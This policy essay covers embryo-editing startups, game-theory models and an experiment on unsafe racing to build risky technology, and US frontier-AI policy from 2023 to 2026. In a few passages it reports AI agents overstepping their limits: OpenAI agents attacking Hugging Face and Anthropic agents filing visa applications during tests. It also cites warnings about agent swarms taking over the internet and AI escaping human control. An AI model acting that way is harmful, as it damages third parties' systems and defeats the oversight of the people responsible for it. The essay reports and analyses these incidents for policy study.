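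Preventive was one of several companies that announced plans around the time of the moratorium call. Lucas Harrington founded it, and Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli founded Manhattan Genomics in New York (Palmgren, *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*, 2025). A third company, Bootstrap Bio, was raising money in June 2025 for work that might eventually enhance desirable traits as well as prevent disease (Bloomberg, *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push*, 2025).

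Bootstrap stopped operating in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics also closed, in March 2026 according to Tie (Undark, 2026). An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, attributes both failures to money problems and internal conflict.

Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, the same month. It is testing base and prime editors on embryos donated by families with inherited diseases, and has not announced a pregnancy. Tie told NPR that she wanted to produce enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban, and that her company had independent oversight. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, worried that the company was moving too fast and giving people false hope. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, doubted that such companies were honest about their aims and said they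 were really in the business of improving babies. Tie says she has no interest in enhancement.

Few couples have a medical need for embryo editing. Most can use IVF and choose an embryo without the mutation, so the Stanford law professor Hank Greely says editing would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction". TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, which quotes him, also describes a Californian couple whose three rounds of IVF produced eight embryos with normal chromosomes, only three of them free of the father's nerve disease. Couples like Rebrikov's, who cannot produce an unaffected embryo, are even rarer.

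Public and scientific opinion may be moving in the companies' favour. TecnoAndroid reports that Columbia University researchers edited early embryos with notable precision in June 2026, and that a European survey published in July found that more people supported embryo editing than opposed it. Many national bans rest partly on safety concerns. Better precision would weaken that argument, and governments would then have to decide whether they object to the technique itself.

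## Models and experiments on racing to build a risky technology

The unilateralist's curse depends on somebody misjudging a project's value. In a race, people may take a dangerous risk even if they all estimate the risk correctly, because each would rather win than lose to a rival. If that pressure is strong enough, a cautious leader and a reckless one will behave much alike. A decision-maker with no rival is a useful starting point for seeing how much the race adds.

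### Without a rival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs the economic growth that AI might bring against the chance that it kills everyone. In the simplest version of his model, as summarised by the Princeton lecture series Markus Academy (2023), a single planner decides how many years to use AI. Each year makes people richer but adds to the chance of extinction. The planner picks the number that maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the well-being people get from consumption.

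Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and that people initially value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. The first year of AI brings a gain worth 10% of annual consumption. It also brings a 1% chance of losing something worth 600% of annual consumption, an expected loss of 6%, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, and life becomes more valuable relative to further growth. The planner stops once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

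How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which economists measure with a coefficient, γ (gamma). The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses value.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Attitudes to risk can therefore matter a great deal when there is no rival, but beliefs about the danger matter just as much. If the annual chance of extinction were 2%, the first year would bring a loss worth 12% of annual consumption for a gain of 10%, and all three planners would refuse to start.

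### The basic race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though they note that the model suits other technology races too. It works like this:

- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill counts for more in the race than cutting corners.
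- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins. At *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

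The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*), which gives the first formula below.

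| What teams know | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en* |
| Only their own | 1 − *n*µ/((*n*+1)*k*) if µ is less than *k*, otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n*+1)µⁿ), where *k* = *e*(*n*−1) + 1 |
| Everybody's | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n*+1)) if µ is less than *e*, otherwise the same plus (µ−*e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n*+1)µⁿ) |

For two teams with µ = 1 and the highest enmity, the first formula gives 1 − 1/(1 × 2), or 50%. The next table compares low enmity (0.2) with high enmity (1), first where cutting corners matters a lot and then where skill matters more.

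| What the two teams know | µ = 1, low enmity | µ = 1, high enmity | µ = 3, low enmity | µ = 3, high enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 44% | 67% | 5% | 15% |
| Both teams' | 19% | 67% | 7% | 30% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer and usually makes it much more dangerous. Knowledge about capability also increases the danger, which surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. A team that does not know whether it is weak has less reason to cut corners on safety. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, so the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak. If they also know one another's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever a rival is close behind.

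Adding teams usually raises the danger. With µ = 1, high enmity and no knowledge of capability, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ = 3 and low enmity, the same change then lowers the chance from 5% to 1%, because the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

The teams in this model don't enjoy risk. They have identical preferences and would all be better off if they could agree to be careful, yet they may still end up with a 67% chance of disaster. A leader's outlook can still affect the risk through enmity, which depends on how bad he thinks it would be to lose. Truman's advisers disagreed about how bad a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb would be. A president who fears his rivals more than the evidence warrants will cut corners even if his tolerance for risk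 is ordinary.

The model simplifies the race considerably by assuming that each team chooses its level of safety once, that the team with the highest score always wins, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. It also excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

### The state that is behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that make repeated decisions. In each period, a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait until it understands the technology better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would also hurt its rival. Each state's knowledge grows by chance, so the one that is behind may catch up. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without danger.

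Stafford and colleagues find that a race is most dangerous when it is close, as people often assume, if enmity is moderate or the state that is behind is too weak to have much chance of winning. In those cases the weaker state waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But if enmity is high and the weaker state's existing technology has a reasonable chance of winning, it deploys that technology before it knows how to make it safe. They compare such a state to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. The leader may then hurry as well, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. Here the danger falls if the weaker state catches up, because it can then compete with a version it understands better.

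The same leader might therefore look patient one year and reckless another because his country's position has changed. This is the best theoretical reason to doubt that observers can infer his temperament from a single decision.

In the model, safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the state that is ahead also waits, and if its rival catches up, both use a safer version. Research that cut the danger of the powerful version from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the chance of a disaster over the whole race, because neither state would hold back. A large enough improvement would make the race safer. At high enmity, safety research is more likely to help from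 the start, because the states would deploy the powerful version anyway.

Where their model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report results for the least dangerous one, but real governments may not coordinate on it. They also caution against concluding that other countries should help a great power catch up. Reducing enmity is safer advice because it never increases the danger in their model.

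### When it helps to know a rival's strength

In the 2013 model the better score always wins, but research is seldom so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add a measure of how decisive a lead is, which they call *m*. If one state's capability minus safety is *k*₁ and its rival's is *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

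1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 88% when *m* is 20. A state therefore gains little by cutting corners when *m* is low, and the danger is usually lower. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the remaining steps become clear.

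Revealing both sides' capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but sacrifice a lot of safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. In the main simulation, with enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. The earlier warning about knowledge therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead can settle. The safest case is still the one where states do not know even their own capability, but no government can choose to return to it.

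Two examples from the 1950s suggest that information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. Better information might have prevented the rush, because when the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, sped up American work on satellites. It showed the Americans that the Soviet Union could already do what they were still attempting, and Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite project he had allowed to drift.

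Both examples are better evidence about speed than about safety, because a country can build missiles quickly without being careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the theory rather than to test it. American politicians also had their own reasons to demand more missiles.

Their model also lets leaders differ in how much they mind a disaster. The model assumes that democracies mind more than autocracies, partly because research on war finds that democracies take more care to limit casualties. If one state minds less, it chooses less safety, and its rival responds by choosing less too. A careful government therefore takes more risk against a careless rival than against a careful one, so leaders' attitudes still matter in a race. This may be a particular problem when one of the rivals is a personalist regime.

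### An experiment with 340 people

Models show how people would behave if they followed the incentives exactly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what real people do. The study recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 340 who finished had an average age of about 28, and roughly 44% were South African and 11% Polish. They received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

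Each participant first chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss for either 2 or 70. The choice measured their willingness to take risks. The software then paired them up, and each played a company competing for "technological supremacy".

In every round, each player chose to develop their technology safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. If both chose safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

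Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who had chosen the unsafe option half the time faced a 30% chance of a setback.

The next table gives the expected earnings, in points, of players who make the same choice in every round, and how often participants actually chose the unsafe option after the first round.

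| Maximum chance of a setback | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Always safe against an unsafe rival | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

In the 60% and 90% groups, two players who always chose safe would have earned far more than two who always chose unsafe, but participants chose unsafe more than half the time. Choosing safe against an unsafe rival paid very little. A player could also exploit a rival who always chose safe by choosing unsafe just once in nine rounds, which was enough to finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that single choice carried only a 10% chance of a setback.

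Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's taste for risk to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

They added the 10% group after seeing these results. Its members chose the unsafe option significantly more often in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant after the analysis controlled for their backgrounds and earlier events in the race. About 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the two groups differed in nationality as well as in the risk they faced.

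The null result on taste for risk is more informative than many because the estimate is fairly precise. Even at the top of the estimate's plausible range, moving from the safest gamble to the riskiest would raise the share of unsafe choices by only about six percentage points. By contrast, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had made one in the previous round.

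The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the pattern seemed to reverse, with those ahead more likely to choose unsafe again. This may be partly because players who often choose unsafe tend to get ahead.

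Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not establish cause and effect. The evidence that people respond to a rival's conduct is fairly good, while the evidence that they respond to falling behind is suggestive, though it agrees with the theory of how a lagging state behaves. A rival's conduct and falling behind both explain these choices better than people's measured willingness to take risks.

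But a gamble over small sums may not capture temperament very well. People who chose the unsafe option in the first round, before seeing any of their rival's choices, were somewhat more likely to keep choosing it. That could reflect a personal tendency that the gamble missed, or a belief about how the rival would behave. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. People might have often chosen the unsafe option just because it paid more in every round.

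### From volunteers to heads of government

The most obvious difference between the experiment and a real race is the stakes. The prize in the experiment was £2, and people may take risks with £2 that they would never take with a country, so the experiment could overstate the effect of a race. It could also understate the effect, because a president who falls behind may fear for his country's safety and his own career, which gives him a much stronger reason to match a rival than any volunteer had.

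Who suffers from a disaster is probably more important. A player who acted unsafely could lose only his own earnings, and one who lost the race was protected from a setback. A disaster involving a dangerous pathogen or a powerful AI may harm people in both countries and in others that never joined the race. This gives a leader less reason to be careful, because most of the harm would fall on other people. But he also cannot escape the danger by letting his rival win, so unlike the players, he has a reason to seek an agreement.

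The volunteers were ordinary people, but leaders are not a random sample of the population. If an extreme taste for risk is more common among leaders, temperament could matter more among them than it did in the experiment. The research on former rebels and nuclear weapons suggests that leaders' backgrounds make a difference. Experiments on politicians would be a better guide than experiments on volunteers or students.

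Leaders also have advisers, who can push towards restraint, as Oppenheimer's committee did, or towards speed, as Ovchinnikov did. The number of competitors differs too, because a president has to consider companies as well as foreign governments. In most versions of the 2013 model, more competitors increase the danger.

The players could not negotiate, but they could verify each other's conduct perfectly, because after each round the screen showed exactly what the rival had done. They still chose the unsafe option 58% of the time overall. Seeing a rival's conduct is therefore probably not enough without some way to make promises or punish those who break them. But players did tend to follow a rival's safe choice with one of their own, which is the kind of response an arms-control agreement relies on. Governments can seldom see a rival's restraint so clearly, as the Soviet distrust of Nixon's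 renunciation showed, so they are less likely to copy it.

Unlike the volunteers, who had to play, a leader can sometimes decline to race, as Nixon did. In the models' terms, he believed losing this particular race would do him little harm.

Finally, the volunteers knew the chance of a setback, but nobody knows the equivalent chance for advanced AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would encourage both to neglect safety and could lead to war. But they expect many policymakers to dismiss as science fiction the idea of AI far more intelligent than people. A leader who holds that view might go just as fast without a rival, and an observer could easily attribute his speed to the race rather than to his disbelief.

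## American presidents and frontier AI, 2023–2026

Comparing Joe Biden with Donald Trump helps, in part, to separate the pressure of a race from a leader's own beliefs. Both dealt with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading American AI developers, and both saw China as the main rival. But Biden required companies to report on their most powerful models, and Trump cancelled the requirement on his first day back in office. The comparison is imperfect because the models of 2026 were far more capable than any Biden had to consider.

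### Biden's commitments and executive order

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in June Biden met researchers in San Francisco (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). In July seven companies promised to test their models for dangers before release and to protect them from theft. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

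Biden's aides said AI both impressed and alarmed him. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of recording. The two men had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David about a rogue AI, which Reed said gave Biden more to worry about. These stories are evidence of how Biden perceived AI's risks, though they come from an aide who was promoting a new policy. They are weak evidence of how much risk he would accept.

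Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the model's security and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. No model known at the time had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold.

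The first of the order's eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure, which, according to the White House text, would require "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". But companies did not need permission to train or release a model. Much of the order also concerned ordinary government business. After nine months, agencies had finished work that included guidance on patents and a report on a federal AI research budget of nearly $3 billion a year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

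The Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute, which made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. The department also proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. His policy gave the government information about frontier AI but no power to slow or stop its development, and the next president could withdraw most of it by signing an order.

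### What Trump repealed and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That July his administration published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 policy actions, intended to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and strengthen America's position abroad. At the launch, Trump said America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", according to CIO Dive.

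Model testing changed less. The administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, in the Action Plan, asked it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers continued a process begun under Biden.

Trump was more aggressive towards the states, which had begun to pass their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December he tried to achieve much the same result without Congress. His order, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took several approaches:

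- The attorney general had to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws and, where federal law allowed, deny those states some of their remaining broadband money.
- The agencies that regulate communications and trade had to consider federal policies that might override state laws.
- Trump's advisers had to draft a national law for Congress. It would override conflicting state laws but leave alone lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own purchases of AI.

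An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the plan depended on judges, on states' need for money and eventually on Congress. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026).

### From the June order to the call for a slowdown

By the spring of 2026, AI models had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to worry national security officials. On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which instructed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with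 other trusted partners.

Trump had postponed an earlier draft of the order a few weeks before, according to *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026). Drafts had reportedly allowed the government 90 days. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials focused on national security and officials opposed to regulation. The final text also says the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release.

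That same month the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the White House had to use export control law because there was no federal law on AI safety. Trump had rejected licensing, but he had now banned AI models, which Biden never did, though Biden had not faced models with these abilities.

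Over the summer, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Companies and security researchers were soon investigating thousands of other incidents, Nautilus reported. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic to warn the public about AI, caused widespread alarm on social media.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted compulsory outside audits of all the leading American companies, evaluators working permanently inside them, and a slower pace of development. He argued that no company could solve the problem alone, and that democracies should also negotiate with China. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, and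 Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

Trump answered two days later on his social network, Truth Social, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the post, quoted in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026), he added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, while Huang was speaking at a conference, and told the audience that the fear of robots taking over was a hoax.

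### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump brought the companies to the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people, but Trump had adopted it as his name for all AI, and that same day he ordered the government to use it. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but those of Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined Biden's commitments in 2023, did not.

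The Accord describes four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains one by one:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
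3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force and is vague even as a promise. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The only thing the companies say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards.

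The criticism slightly understates the commitment. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence in which the companies say they "are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. But the accord does not define terms such as "alignment" or set a deadline or penalty. Each company chooses its own auditor, and nobody has to publish what the auditor finds. The accord also omits the slower pace Amodei had asked for.

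Amodei signed but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord's text is consistent with either view, since it says that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

The federal measures since 2023 differ less in strength than the two presidents' speeches would suggest.

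| Measure | What it asked of companies | Compulsory? | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's commitments, 2023 | Test models and protect them from theft | No | No |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Report on very large models and their safety tests | Yes | No |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Give the government up to 30 days of early access | No | No |
| Ban on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Comply with export controls | Yes | Yes, for about two weeks |
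| Accord, September 2026 | Adopt internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No | No |

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is an advisory body, and Trump can ignore its advice or disband it.

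The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That gives it until 12 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times, its report must cover subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. At the first meeting, members asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules.

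The Force seems most likely to produce a real obligation in incident reporting. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of problems, and Michael is building a system for companies to report hacks and safeguard failures. The warning followed the discovery that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton cited the case to explain why the Force was considering compulsory reporting, and he insisted that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website (MeriTalk, 2026). A legal duty to report would restore part of what Trump repealed in 2025, though Biden's rule covered training and safety tests rather than accidents.

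In November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which has absorbed the group created to fight state AI laws. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its purpose as coordinating enforcement and protecting American technology from foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters. The task force also advises on legislation that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Its founding memorandum focuses much more on people misusing AI than on companies losing control of it.

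The Accord gained its first deadlines on 3 December, when members of the Force met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, but they carry no penalty, and the companies still set the standards the auditors will apply.

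Some Democrats doubt the Force can achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce concrete protections or just good publicity.

### The case for speed

The administration argues mainly that slowing down would be a great risk for the United States. AI could decide which country has the stronger economy and armed forces, and Trump sums this up as "Whoever wins AI, wins". If American companies pause and Chinese ones do not, the most capable systems may end up under a government that Americans cannot vote out and whose laboratories they cannot inspect. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for almost two decades after signing a treaty against them, which is a precedent for doubting an agreement without verification.

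Speed can also improve safety. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker, but it can also help the owner fix the flaws first. The June order created a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs. It also told officials to give organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks access to defensive tools and, where appropriate, advanced models. Delaying the best American models would delay these defences, and hackers might get similar tools elsewhere.

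The administration also argues that regulation can itself do harm. HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* reports that state legislators have introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. A start-up has fewer lawyers than Google to deal with 50 sets of rules. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect established companies from new competitors. He added that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could stop without anyone's permission, and that the risk of lawsuits already gave it a reason to. Early rules can also be too strict, as the first recombinant DNA guidelines probably were.

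The argument about China is strongest if the two countries are close in AI. But Trump says the United States is ahead, and in the 2013 race model, a team that knows it has a large lead can be more careful. A short delay to test an AI model might then do little to weaken the US position. To argue against even a short delay, the administration would have to show that the lead is too small or that one delay would lead to many others.

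Sacks is right that each company can stop on its own, but a company that stops alone loses ground to the others. If rival companies agreed to slow down, they might break antitrust law, so they have a good reason to want the government involved. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds the value of everything it owns.

Avoiding 50 sets of state rules is a good reason to pass a single national law, but not a reason to make that law weak. Congress had not passed such a law by the time the administration began suing the states.

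### Governors as a check

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, has influenced AI companies more than any other state leader because many of them are based there. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. Newsom objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. Several leading companies and members of Congress from California had also opposed it.

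California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts for advice after vetoing an earlier bill, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law without the earlier bill's compulsory audits. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on frontier models in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order against state regulation. Illinois has since adopted an audit law.

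Newsom's temperament presumably did not change much in a year. The second bill required less of the companies and drew on advice he had commissioned, so it was politically easier to sign. He also had reasons to satisfy both sides, since California depends on taxes from technology companies and he was becoming one of Trump's most prominent Democratic opponents.

State laws have already affected the national debate. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", which would build federal law from recent and pending state laws (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company that must follow several state laws may prefer one federal law, even a fairly demanding one. A bipartisan draft in Congress would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden some state laws.

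Governors cannot replace a president, however. They do not have the NSA's classified tests and cannot negotiate with China. A court or a new federal law could cancel their work, and a governor who wants to attract companies may not want to restrain them. But the states have kept some legal duties in force while the federal government relied on promises, and a president cannot dismiss a governor as he can members of his own task force.

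### Why the two presidents chose differently

Trump's remark about a strong and smart president suggests great confidence in his own judgment, which helps explain why his administration prefers powers he can use case by case, such as the ban on Anthropic's models, to a board that could overrule him. A general taste for risk explains much less. In May 2025 he suspended research on dangerous pathogens while his administration was removing restrictions on AI, so his attitude to risk must depend on the danger.

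The two presidents seem to have differed more in how they perceived the risk than in how much risk they would accept. Biden's aides said he found AI alarming, while Trump dismissed the fear of machines taking over. A short time horizon cannot easily explain Trump's position. Amodei's warning was about the next six to twelve months and Trump's term lasts until January 2029, so if Trump had believed the warning, he would have expected to be in office for the disaster. His administration did react quickly when it thought people might use Anthropic's models for hacking, which is a familiar crime. It seems to take misuse seriously and to doubt that AI could escape human control.

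Public statements are weak evidence of private belief, though, and Trump had reasons to sound calm. In his December order, he credited his policies with "trillions of dollars of investments", and Basu reports that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Anthropic's leaked plans for selling shares pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion. A president who called the technology dangerous might frighten investors and slow an economy that voters hold him responsible for. Biden had the same incentive in 2023, but far less money was at stake.

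Rivalry with China alone cannot explain the difference, because Biden felt it too and responded partly by restricting China's access to advanced chips. In December 2025, three days before his order against state AI laws, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. But the decision is hard to reconcile with the view that beating China overrides everything else, and it suggests that trade and Nvidia's interests also mattered.

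The AI companies have tried to please Trump. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which is openly hostile to him, cites their donations to his White House ballroom and their need for government contracts. But when the leaders of several of the largest companies wanted a slowdown in September 2026, he refused. Industry money does not explain that decision unless some donors mattered much more than others.

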